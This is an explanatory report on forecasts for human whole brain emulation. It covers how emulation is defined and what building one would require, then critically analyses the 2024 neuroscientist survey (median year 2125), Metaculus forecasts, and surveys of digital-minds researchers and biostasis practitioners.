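# When will whole brain emulation arrive? What experts have said, and why the evidence is thin

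## What is whole brain emulation, and what would count as its arrival?

Whole brain emulation (WBE), informally called uploading, is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. A program would model an entire brain at some chosen level of detail, and it would behave as the original does because it carries out the same processes. Nobody has done this for a human, or convincingly even for a worm. Forecasts for human WBE range from the 2040s to well past 2100, partly because forecasters disagree about neuroscience and partly because they are dating different events.

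### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's software by imitating its low-level workings. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied it to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a two-day workshop in Oxford. In their usage, a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation has to reproduce the chain of causes inside the system that produces those outputs, "at some suitable level of description".

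They give a strict version in a footnote. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, given an input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if the same inputs, from nearly the same starting state, give the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f after a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so using G to correct the results of a different rule is not enough.

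Brains probably fail this strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model and the brain behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of a woman that met this standard would say things she might have said, but it would not predict what she says next Tuesday.

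Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation and illustrate it with a diary. A language model trained on everything a person wrote in their diary would reproduce their style and opinions very well. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, its answer would most likely be made up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. The language model is a simulation, however good its imitation, and a forecaster who judges by conversation alone could mistake it for an emulation.

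It is hard to say what "some suitable level of description" would be. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract information-processing modules, through networks of spiking neurons (level 4) and the electrical behaviour of parts of each cell (level 5), to proteins, single molecules and quantum interactions. WBE depends on what they call scale separation, which means that below some level between the whole brain and the atom, the fine detail stops mattering to the larger dynamics, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. They concede that WBE is infeasible if no such level exists. If one does, nobody yet knows which it is, and each more detailed level takes more computing power to emulate.

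The builders of a whole brain emulation would need to know what the brain's components are and how each responds to its neighbours, but they would not need a theory of how those components add up to intelligence.

### What it takes to build one

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model from both.

Researchers record neurons in the living animal by inserting electrodes, or by engineering the neurons to glow when active and filming them through a microscope. The recordings show how fast and in what patterns neurons fire, which a wiring diagram alone can't show, and researchers later use them to test whether the finished model is good enough. No one has yet recorded every neuron of any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the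 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*.

To map a brain, technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and their connections. Electron microscopes capture the shapes of cells well but their chemistry poorly, so the map leaves out much of what determines the strength of a connection.

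Modelling turns the data into equations. A simple digital neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, while a detailed one tracks the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Both have parameters that modellers must set from the recordings, or infer from the anatomy where there are no recordings. The modellers can then connect the model to a virtual or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

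In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom gave a slightly different list: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. They expected interpretation to supply the simulation's parameters, and did not list recording live activity as a separate capability. The difference matters most for large brains, because Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse brain, let alone a human one. Emulating brains that large will therefore require inferring function from structure.

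The sizes involved, from the figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected:

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Largest part with a synapse-level reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | entire nervous system |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | entire brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | about 1 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.4 million mm³ | about 1 mm³, mostly uncorrected |

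The fly has nearly 500 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse 500 times as many as the fly, and the human about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. Brain volume, which determines how much tissue microscopes have to image, grows even faster. A mouse brain is some 10,000 times the volume of a fly's. The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, close to the fly's count, and the two species are the favourites for a first complete emulation.

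### The lowest bar

How much of this must a model contain before it deserves the name? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report, define a "minimal brain emulation" by five requirements:

- it covers approximately all the neurons
- an accurate connectome, down to the synapse, constrains its wiring
- it represents the diversity of cell types
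- its neurons are at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single spot without internal geography
- it runs at the timescale on which neurons fire

A model that meets all five criteria is only a candidate. Its faithfulness, meaning how closely its predictions match the biological brain, has to be measured separately. The criteria also don't cover learning, so a model with frozen connections could qualify even though it would never form a lasting memory.

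The same team has also used stricter definitions. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), a lay companion by Schons, the physician who led the project, adopts a working definition of "biologically faithful" emulation that adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting hormone-like signalling systems, neurons with several internal compartments, and a virtual body. This raises the requirement roughly from level 4 to level 5 on the 2008 scale.

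Even the definition of "whole" has changed. An earlier version of the report counted a model as whole-brain if it had at least 90% of the neurons, while the web edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. A 2024 fruit fly model has about 127,400 of some 140,000 neurons, or 91%, so it meets the old threshold but not the new one.

### Four events that "arrival" could mean

The weakest event that could count as arrival is running a human-scale model. In 2024, a team at Fudan University did this with 86 billion digital neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at 1/120 of natural speed and with wiring extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan. Because the wiring was guessed, the model doesn't qualify as even a minimal emulation, and hardly anyone would call it arrival. But a headline about "a simulation of the human brain" may refer only to a model like this.

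A validated generic emulation requires much more. A generic emulation draws on data from many individuals and does not represent any particular person or animal. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's corresponding criterion, it should show the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species. They also define a lower level, a "functional" emulation, which need only produce basic brain activity of the right kind, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a sensible validation test for worms: the model should react to a poke or a light as the real worm would, and its behaviour should not drift further from a worm's over time. A generic human emulation would be harder to validate because there is no original person to compare it with.

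A person-specific emulation keeps the memories and character of one individual. Sandberg and Bostrom require that its activity resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and that it retain most of that brain's memories and skills. This is what most people picture when they hear "uploading", and it will probably arrive later than a generic emulation. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) predicts that the first emulations will be generic, because no single brain will yield enough data and builders will have to pool data from many. A person-specific emulation can't rely on pooled data, at least for whatever makes that person distinct.

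Three further criteria in the 2008 roadmap concern social role, conscious experience and personal identity. The last two are philosophical, and no measurement on the model would obviously settle them. When Muehlhauser (2014) asked the neuroscientist Randal Koene for estimates in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he first specified that he meant the social-role criterion, to set consciousness aside. Few people who ask for a date are that careful. The social-role criterion is still broad. It covers an emulation that can do all the tasks of some human job, which a generic emulation might manage, and also, in the limiting case, one that people who knew the original person can't tell from her.

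Arrival could also mean the point at which an emulation becomes affordable. Sandberg and Bostrom include price in their forecasting method, which estimates the earliest time when the resources will exist to produce an emulation at a given level of detail for a given sum. The date depends heavily on the sum. Extrapolating from current equipment costs, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, even if software takes over the correction of traced neurons. Running the emulation would cost extra, and he estimates it would take some 20,000 GPUs for the simplest kind of neuron. The costs of scanning and running need not fall together. Once one good emulation exists, copying the file is cheap and hardware is the main expense, but each new person needs a new scan. Forecasts of the economic effects of copyable workers therefore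 depend mainly on the running cost, while the cost of a scan matters more to people hoping to be uploaded.

Two neuroscientists could agree on what will happen and still give different dates for the arrival of whole brain emulation. Suppose both expect a validated generic human emulation in 2049, a person-specific one in 2075, and a price that an ordinary household could pay in 2100. (The first date is near Schons's optimistic estimate; the other two are invented for the example.) If one counts the first generic emulation as arrival and the other counts household affordability, they will answer 2049 and 2100. No experiment could narrow that 51-year gap, because it comes only from how they define arrival.

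### How to read a date

Many published dates come without a probability. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away", which might mean a 50% chance or a 90% one. A median year is more definite. If a forecaster's median is 2070, she thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival by then and a 50% chance of arrival later or never. The median isn't necessarily the year she thinks most likely, and arrival in 2055 would not prove her wrong. A group's median year is the middle forecaster's, and doesn't show how much the forecasts vary. A 10/50/90% forecast also shows how uncertain the forecaster is. Years of 2045, 2070 and 2150 mean a 10% chance of arrival by 2045, a 50% chance by 2070 and a 90% chance by 2150, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival later or never. Anyone who thinks there is more than a 10% chance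 that WBE never arrives cannot give a 90% year.

A conditional forecast holds only if something else is true. For example, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, given success with a brain of under a million neurons. He allows 20 to 50 extra years for the human emulation, so his range runs to the late 2090s even if the condition is met. An unconditional forecast must also account for how likely the condition is. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of WBE by 2060 assuming it is possible at all, and thinks it 70% likely to be possible, her unconditional chance by 2060 is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Her unconditional median falls later, in the year when the conditional figure reaches about 71%. If she thought WBE less than 50% likely to be possible, she would have no unconditional median year. For a condition such as "AI progress stops", she would also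 need an estimate for the case where AI progress continues, since WBE could arrive then too.

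## What did neuroscientists say when they were surveyed?

In a 2024 survey of neuroscientists, the median estimate for the arrival of human WBE was 2125. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) describe the survey in *What are memories made of?*, published in PLoS ONE in June 2025. They were mainly asking about memory. They wanted to know whether neuroscientists think the brain's stable physical structure stores long-term memories, and whether anyone could in principle read a memory out of that structure after death. They included WBE as a hypothetical test. If an emulation built from an animal's brain structure remembered what the animal had learned, the structure must have held the memory. The dates came from one of six sections in the 28-question survey.

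### Who answered

The team emailed two groups between August and October 2024. They called the first the "Engram Experts" (an engram is the physical trace a memory leaves in the brain). They found its addresses in papers on engrams, papers that used electron microscopy to study learning or memory, and a 2024 book on the subject. For the second group, they used every address printed with an abstract in the 2022 to 2024 booklets of COSYNE, a computational and systems neuroscience conference.

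| | Engram Experts | COSYNE Neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Working addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Responses | 33 | 279 |
| Response rate | 12.1% | 7.3% |
| Finished the survey | 25 | 205 |
| Gift card for finishing | $75 | $20 |

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report a sample of 312 neuroscientists, but 82 of them did not finish the survey, and the emulation questions were in the fifth of six sections. The dates therefore probably come from about 230 people, or 5.6% of those with working addresses. About 89% of them came from COSYNE, so the medians mostly reflect the views of computational and systems neuroscientists. The smaller group could have included specialists in mapping brains with electron microscopes, but there can't have been many of them.

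A low response rate distorts a survey most when people's reasons for replying are connected to their answers. If uploading enthusiasts had been more likely to reply than everyone else, the dates would come out too early. The team argues that the invitation described only a survey on the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts had no special reason to reply. That seems a good answer to this particular worry.

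They also point out that about three-quarters of those who began the survey finished it, which is a weaker argument. The quarter who left could still have affected the results if they quit when they reached the stranger questions. Some evidence suggests they left earlier. *New Poll Suggests About 29% of Neuroscientists Doubt the Synaptic Memory Theory* (2025), a blog post hostile to the survey, gives the raw counts for question 11, which was about synapses and came well before the emulation section. The counts add up to 230, the number of people who finished. Unless those counts leave out people who quit later, almost everyone who reached question 11 finished the survey.

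The payments probably helped too. The team first offered no payment to a tenth of the COSYNE list, got far fewer replies from them, and then extended the $20 to everybody. Payment attracts people who don't care much about the topic, and a survey like this should include them. It may also attract more junior researchers, for whom $20 for 20 minutes is more worthwhile. This is less of a concern because respondents with and without a doctorate did not differ detectably on the questions about preserved brains.

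### The dates they gave

Respondents had to say "by which year there will have existed a whole brain emulation" for three species, and one emulated individual was enough for each. They gave a year for 10%, 50% and 90% confidence. The medians were:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

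Each figure is a separate median, so possibly no respondent gave all three dates for humans (2075, 2125 and 2200).

The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". This demanding standard requires a match to one particular brain, which makes the event closer to a person-specific emulation than to a generic one. But a single success anywhere would count, whatever it cost, so respondents who took the wording seriously were estimating when the first person would be uploaded.

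The median respondent gave just a 10% chance that the worm would be emulated by 2035, even though researchers have already mapped its whole nervous system. Respondents must have thought it would take another decade or two to determine what the map leaves out, such as how strong each connection is and how each cell responds.

The gaps between the median dates for different species are odd. The medians put the mouse 20 years after the worm, which has less than 1/200,000 as many neurons, and the human 60 years after the mouse, which has about 1/1,200 as many. If difficulty rose steadily with each tenfold increase in neurons, the first gap would be larger. The pattern could be reasonable, since absolute cost may matter more than ratios, and researchers can't open up living people to record from them as they do with mice. But many respondents may have had a rough picture of the next few decades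 and just chose a distant date for humans.

### What "2125" stands for

Respondents had to round their answers to the closest of these options: 2025, 2035, 2045, 2055, 2065, 2075, 2085, 2095, 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". The options are ten years apart up to 2095, and the gaps after that are 30, 25 and 50 years.

Respondents had to choose the nearest option, and the options on either side of 2125 were 2095 and 2150, so an answer of "2125" stands for anything from about 2110 to 2137. The human 10% year is much more precise, because "2075" covers only 2070 to 2080. The 90% year is much less precise, because "2200" covers everything from 2175 onwards, including a year as late as 2600. 2125 was also almost exactly a century away when the survey went out, so anyone who thought "about a hundred years" could choose it directly.

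A coarse grid can also make a median look more reliable than it is. Suppose that 113 of the 230 respondents chose 2095 or earlier as their 50% year for humans. The median would then be 2125, but if three more had done so, it would have been 2095. Chance could easily produce that difference. Even in a perfectly random sample of 230, the 95% confidence interval for a median runs from about the 100th answer to the 131st. That range could cover one option or several, depending on how the answers were spread.

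Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues do not explain in the paper how they counted answers of "Never". The natural method is to rank them after 2200, so that each one pushes the median later, as it should. If they instead dropped those answers, the median year would describe only the people who thought WBE likely enough to give it a date.

According to the paper, 10.3% of respondents, or about 24 of 230, put the chance of human WBE ever being achievable below 10%. They presumably chose "Never" for their 10% year and, to be consistent, must have chosen it for their 50% year too. The median 50% year falls between the 115th and 116th answers if they are included, and between the 103rd and 104th if they are not. If the 103rd to 116th answers were all "2125", dropping the 24 changes nothing, but if those answers span more than one option, the median moves by a quarter of a century or more. More than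 24 people probably answered "Never" for their 50% year, because anyone who put the overall chance between 10% and 50% should have done so too.

The 10.3% means that roughly nine in ten respondents gave human WBE at least a 10% chance of happening eventually. A respondent could give that answer and still think WBE unlikely.

### Whether a preserved brain would be enough

The team also asked two questions about what was possible, rather than when it might happen. Both involved aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, a laboratory method of fixing a brain chemically and then cooling it into a glass-like solid. All activity stops, but the cells and their connections stay in place. The team asked respondents to assume that the procedure had gone perfectly.

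In one scenario, scientists have a detailed structural map of an animal's preserved brain and many activity recordings from other members of its species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the scientists could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. In the other scenario, the scientists also have detailed recordings from that animal's own cells, and the median estimate was 62%. The first scenario is more realistic for humans, because researchers are far from recording every neuron even in a mouse.

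The 40% applies only to emulation using data from a preserved brain. A respondent could think a preserved brain is useless for this purpose and still expect WBE by some other method. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* misreported the figure as neuroscientists' average estimate of the chance that human brain emulation will ever be possible.

Even so, the 62% is hard to reconcile with the dates. The median respondent was 90% confident of a worm emulation by 2055 and a human one by 2200. But half the respondents gave no more than a 62% chance that a complete structural map and recordings from the same animal would be enough, and that is close to the best data anyone could hope for. People with that much doubt should not be 90% confident that an emulation will exist by any date.

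Dropping the "Never" answers might explain the human figure, but it probably doesn't explain the worm figure, since few people are likely to have answered "Never" for the worm. Respondents may have had a looser idea of emulation in mind when they chose dates, and accepted a virtual worm that crawled and fed convincingly, whether or not it kept its memories. Or they may have assumed that WBE is possible. In that case 2125 is a conditional forecast, and for someone who thinks WBE is 62% likely to be possible, the unconditional chance of it arriving by that year is 31%.

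### Split views on memory

Respondents also estimated the probability that a brain preserved in this way would retain enough information for someone to decode "at least some long-term memories". The median was 41%, but few respondents seem to have given an answer close to that. The answers peaked near 10% and 75%, and a statistical test supported the existence of two clusters (p = 0.011).

When answers cluster like this, a small change in the sample can shift the median a lot. The median was 50% among the COSYNE respondents alone. Adding the Engram Experts, who made up about a ninth of the sample and had a median of 30%, lowered it to 41%.

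The figure is also strangely close to the 40% for building an emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that an emulation would presumably need far more of the stored information than decoding a memory or two, so the emulation question should have got a clearly lower number. Respondents may have been reporting a general attitude to preserved brains, without working out what each task requires. The correlation of 0.52 between the two sets of answers is consistent with this.

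The earlier questions suggest where respondents disagreed. Most (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neurons' connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular details. Fewer (45.6%) agreed that a complete static snapshot of a brain, down to its individual biomolecules, would in theory let someone read out even one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked to tick anything else that might be necessary, 46.5% chose measurements of the brain's changing activity, 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states, and 37.0% chose records of what it sensed and did. Only 5.2% thought quantum-level properties would be necessary.

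Respondents also disagreed about how much detail a scan would need. Most thought it could ignore the individual atoms within biomolecules, and most thought it would have to capture at least some of the biomolecules' types and locations. That is finer detail than the cell shapes that electron microscopes record well. This matters for the date because, if emulation needs molecular detail, it will require a kind of scanner that nobody has yet used on a whole brain.

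McKenzie, one of the three who ran the survey, thinks the doubters' main objection was that structure alone is not enough, and that scientists would need recordings from each individual brain (*How likely is brain preservation to work?*, 2024). He considers this objection very unlikely to be right, because long-term memories survive cardiac arrest, when the brain's activity stops, so something stable must be storing them.

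That argument is good, but a respondent could accept that a synapse holds a memory through an hour without neural activity and still doubt that anyone could tell what the synapse does from an image of it. McKenzie answers that scientists would learn to infer function from structure if they did enough experiments on other brains, but nobody has shown this for a whole brain.

### What expertise predicted

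The respondents with the most expertise generally didn't agree with each other or differ from the rest in a consistent direction. On the memory-decoding question, self-rated expertise in memory storage or brain preservation had almost no relation to the probability a respondent gave (correlations of −0.08 and −0.01). Expertise in neural modelling went with slightly higher estimates (0.14), but this could easily be chance. Answers didn't clearly differ between people who worked mainly in a wet lab, on theory or on both.

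Older respondents tended to give lower probabilities (−0.23). People who rated themselves more expert on memory were slightly more likely to doubt that anyone could build an emulation from a preserved brain without prior recordings. By far the strongest predictor of a person's estimate on the decoding question was their guess about what other neuroscientists would say (0.76). Optimists and sceptics alike tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them. Given the two peaks, many of them must have been wrong about a large part of the field.

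The comparison between the two groups needs more caution than the paper's abstract suggests. The Engram Experts' median was 30%, compared with 50% for the COSYNE respondents. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but with only about 25 Engram Experts, the test would miss even a fairly large real difference. The team call the Engram Experts an internal control, meaning a check on whether COSYNE attendees are unusual, but the group is too small to be a good check. The paper also doesn't give separate dates for the two groups, so readers can't tell whether the memory specialists would have put human WBE later than 2125.

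### Who ran it, and what critics have said

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie all have connections to brain preservation. The competing-interests statement in the preprint of their paper, *What are memories made of?*, lists Kendziorra as chief executive and a shareholder of Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that offers to preserve people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. He is also president of the board of the European Biostasis Foundation and a shareholder and director of Oxford Cryotechnology, which researches cryopreservation. McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, a non-profit that preserves brains. The study was funded by a grant from CryoDAO, a Swiss research association whose board includes Kendziorra. The statement lists no competing interests for Zeleznikow-Johnston, but he published a book in 2024 subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*.

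These interests matter more for the probabilities than for the dates. Anyone selling or promoting preservation benefits if experts think that preserved brains retain memories. They have much less reason to want an early date for WBE, because a preserved brain is meant to last until the technology arrives. The team also posted the questions and all the responses online so that others can redo the analysis.

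The most detailed criticism comes from the blog post that supplied the counts for question 11. Its author denies that brains store memories at all and wanted the survey to offer a "spiritual, psychic or metaphysical" option, so the post calls for caution. But the author is right to complain that some questions came after text that leaned towards an answer. Before the question on whether memories lie mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, for instance, respondents read that some neuroscientists had suggested they do, with a citation to a paper. This could have inflated the 70.5%.

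*New Poll Suggests About 29% of Neuroscientists Doubt the Synaptic Memory Theory* also objects that, because the survey was sent by email, respondents had only a promise of anonymity and might have given the answers they thought were expected. That is possible, although it seems less likely given how widely their answers on preserved brains varied. The 29% in the post's title is a little misleading. Of the 68 people it counts as doubters, 37 answered "Not sure" and only 31, or about 13% of the 230 respondents, disagreed.

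Neither complaint is directly about the dates, but the order of the questions may have affected them. Respondents went through several pages about reading memories from perfectly preserved brains before they reached the timing questions, which may have made emulation seem more feasible than it would have without that introduction. The team's paper does not mention varying the order of the questions.

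Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list several limits of their survey, none of which much affects the date of 2125. They did not distinguish between types of long-term memory, such as remembering an event and knowing how to ride a bicycle. They grouped brain imaging together with quite different kinds of laboratory work, and they would like the survey repeated at broader neuroscience conferences. They also admit that perfect preservation may be hard to achieve outside the laboratory.

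More importantly, the team admits that they had only informally reviewed respondents' hundreds of comments when they published. Some people who had agreed with a statement about memory added that it could "go either way" or called their own answer "wild speculation". Others were unsure what "emulation" meant. The team kept apparently contradictory answers to avoid picking and choosing among respondents, and they argue that many of the contradictions reflect sophisticated reasoning. That may be true for the memory questions, but it is less reassuring for the dates, because the median may mix answers about different events.

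McKenzie has called for someone to repeat the survey to see whether opinion is shifting. As of December 2026, no one appears to have asked a new sample of neuroscientists the timing questions. The same three researchers did run a follow-up with doctors, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). In October 2025 they asked 334 US physicians to imagine a patient whose brain was intact down to the synapses after preservation. The physicians' median estimate of the probability that the brain still held enough information for revival to be possible one day was 25.5%, well below the neuroscientists' 40%. The scenario and wording were different, so the gap may not reflect a real difference between the professions, and the physicians gave no dates for WBE. The researchers do acknowledge in this second paper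 that they kept the questions in a fixed order and so can't rule out that the order affected the answers.

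## Which other groups have been asked?

Several other groups have answered questions about WBE, but only the forecasters on the website Metaculus have given a date. Their median is November 2073, about half a century before the neuroscientists' 2125. Other surveys asked whether an emulation could be conscious, whether it could revive the dead, or whether some other technology would arrive first. The answers provide some evidence about feasibility, but nobody can derive a year from them without adding assumptions.

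### The Metaculus forecasters

Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast. On a question about timing, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible years, and the site combines these forecasts into one distribution. By autumn 2025, 173 people had forecast on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019), and the combined median was November 2073. The combined forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival before January 2042 and a 25% chance of arrival after 2207 or never. The site also displays these two dates beside Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016).

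The Metaculus forecasters and the neuroscientists disagree mostly about this century. The median neuroscientist gave WBE a 10% chance of arriving by 2075, while the Metaculus crowd gave it more than 50%. For arrival by 2200, the median neuroscientist's estimate rose to 90%, but the crowd's was only 75% even by 2207. The crowd therefore gives more weight to both an early arrival and a very long wait.

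Part of the gap could come from definitions. The title of the Metaculus arrival question refers to a brain "successfully emulated in full", and "successfully" could mean many things. *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, an older Metaculus question on whether emulation will be the first route to human-level AI, defines success more fully. It requires a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.) emulated human", based on direct simulation of the connectome. A generic emulation could meet that definition, whereas the neuroscientists' survey required a match to one particular brain. Forecasters who had the older definition in mind when they answered the arrival question were estimating the date of an easier event.

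They also seem to expect the first emulation to be expensive. In a companion question, 41 forecasters gave a median of $7,620 for one hour of the first emulation's subjective time, or about $67 million for a year of continuous experience. The middle half of the distribution ran from $138 to $381,000, so they were very uncertain. In *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), Metaculus forecasters estimate the largest number of people who will be uploaded in any five-year period. The median of 52 forecasters has moved between about 75,000 and 94,000 in different readings, which is very small for a technology that some people hope will end death. Even if the Metaculus crowd is right about 2073, people who want to be uploaded themselves can expect to wait longer.

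The crowd's date comes from 173 people who were not selected for knowledge of neuroscience. They chose to answer, so they are probably more interested in emulation than most people are. The group is also small by the site's standards, since about 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will appear. Some of the 173 may have entered a forecast in 2019 and never looked at it again.

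Forecasters on Metaculus earn points for accuracy, which gives them a reason to think carefully and helps them learn from their mistakes. This works well for questions that resolve within a year or two. But the emulation question stays open until the end of 2100 and is scheduled to resolve in 2300, so a forecaster whose prediction of 2073 is badly wrong may well die before losing any points for it.

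The crowd's early dates are also in tension with another forecast on the same site. Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) posted the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened*, where AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. In November 2025, 76 forecasters put the chance at 1%. In a 2026 reading, 85 forecasters put it at 4.5%, and the median Metaculus date for the first general AI system was November 2030, which would put the five-year mark in late 2035.

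Together, these figures imply about a 4.5% chance of uploading by the end of 2035 and a 25% chance of WBE by the start of 2042. The probability would have to rise by more than three percentage points a year over those six years, and then by less than one point a year until 2073. Someone could believe this if they thought AI would need several years to solve the problem and would then either solve it quickly or not at all. A more mundane explanation is that different people answered the two questions, and that "uploading" suggested something more demanding than "emulation". Either way, the 2042 figure deserves less trust than the median. The uploading forecast also rose from 1% to 4.5% with only nine more forecasters, which shows how easily a small group's estimate can change.

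### People who study conscious machines

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations, and their own professional contacts, and also approached people who had published on consciousness or AI welfare. The sample included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, but neuroscientists were not a separate group.

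Two of the questions compared brain simulations with other kinds of computer system. Participants first estimated how likely it was that each kind could in principle have subjective experiences. They then divided 100% between the possible answers to which kind would be the first digital mind.

| | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) | Will be the first digital mind (mean) |
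|---|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% | 18.0% |
| Machine learning systems | 70% | 50% | 47.1% |
| Other systems, such as quantum or brain-like hardware | 85% | 10% | 12.2% |
| No digital mind, ever | n/a | 20% | 24.5% |

Participants thought a brain simulation was the best candidate for consciousness, but they expected machine learning to achieve it first, for reasons more practical than philosophical. Companies already build machine learning systems and are investing enormous sums in them, while emulation still lacks adequate scanners and computing power. One participant pointed to large brain projects that had "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals". The comments on timing gave no dates. Some said that a WBE, if anyone ever creates one, will probably come in the distant future or after AGI, and others noted that AI could speed up its arrival.

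The 15% is the chance that a brain simulation will be the first digital mind, not the chance that WBE will ever happen. Someone who is certain that WBE will arrive in 2060 should give it a 0% chance of being first if she is also certain that a conscious chatbot will arrive in 2040. A brain simulation can't be first unless someone builds one, so a participant who gave 15% must think it at least 15% likely that a conscious brain simulation will exist one day, and could think it 90% likely.

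The survey's category, "brain simulations", also differs somewhat from human WBE. Caviola and Saad gave whole-brain emulations of humans or animals as examples, so a participant could reasonably have included looser models too. But the survey counted only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare (the capacity to be benefited or harmed), which would seem to exclude an emulated fly. A human emulation that behaved perfectly but felt nothing would not count either, although it would be WBE under most definitions forecasters use.

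The median participant in the survey gave a 20% chance of a digital mind by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These figures are the most likely to confuse someone looking for a WBE forecast, because they cover digital minds of every kind, and participants mostly expected the first to come from machine learning. The 2050 figure is therefore mainly a forecast about conscious AI.

Multiplying the 15% by the 65% for 2100 does not give the probability of WBE by that date. The result, about 10%, is at best the chance that a brain simulation arrives by 2100 and is also the first digital mind, so it leaves out every case in which WBE arrives second. Even that estimate assumes that brain simulations are as likely to be first if digital minds arrive early as if they arrive late. The participants' comments suggest otherwise. Some thought that brain simulations would come first only if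 machine learning stalled, which would presumably take decades to become clear.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. This could affect the results considerably, because estimates varied by expertise. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 50% among AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so the last figure could easily be due to chance. Still, people tend to study things they expect to happen, so a survey of WBE researchers would have the same problem.

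The participants were fairly consistent. Caviola and Saad asked them in two different ways how likely it was that no digital mind would ever exist, and 69.5% gave two answers within five percentage points of each other. This suggests they read the questions carefully, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate.

### People who work in biostasis

Biostasis organisations preserve people after death, and WBE is one proposed way to revive them, so biostasis practitioners have had more reason than most to think about whether WBE is feasible. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 practitioners to answer a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 (48%) did. Most of the 22 did research, and 59% had been involved in the field for at least ten years.

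The team asked each practitioner how likely it was that WBE would one day be technically able to revive "any people" preserved by the end of 2025. The mean answer was 62%. It was 53% for molecular nanotechnology, which would repair or rebuild the brain with atomically precise machines, and 23% for repairing the preserved cells in place with less precise devices.

Practitioners had to assume that any of these technologies that could ever be practical was within reach, and that the preserved people were still in storage. They also had to ignore whether humanity would survive that long. The 62% is therefore a conditional forecast with no deadline, and a practitioner who expected WBE in 2900 could have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2050.

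In some ways, a yes to this question requires more than WBE being possible. The brains of people preserved up to 2025 may have deteriorated before preservation or been damaged by the procedure, so a technology that worked on a perfectly preserved brain could still fail on these. But the question is about "any people", so a single success with the best-preserved brain would be enough.

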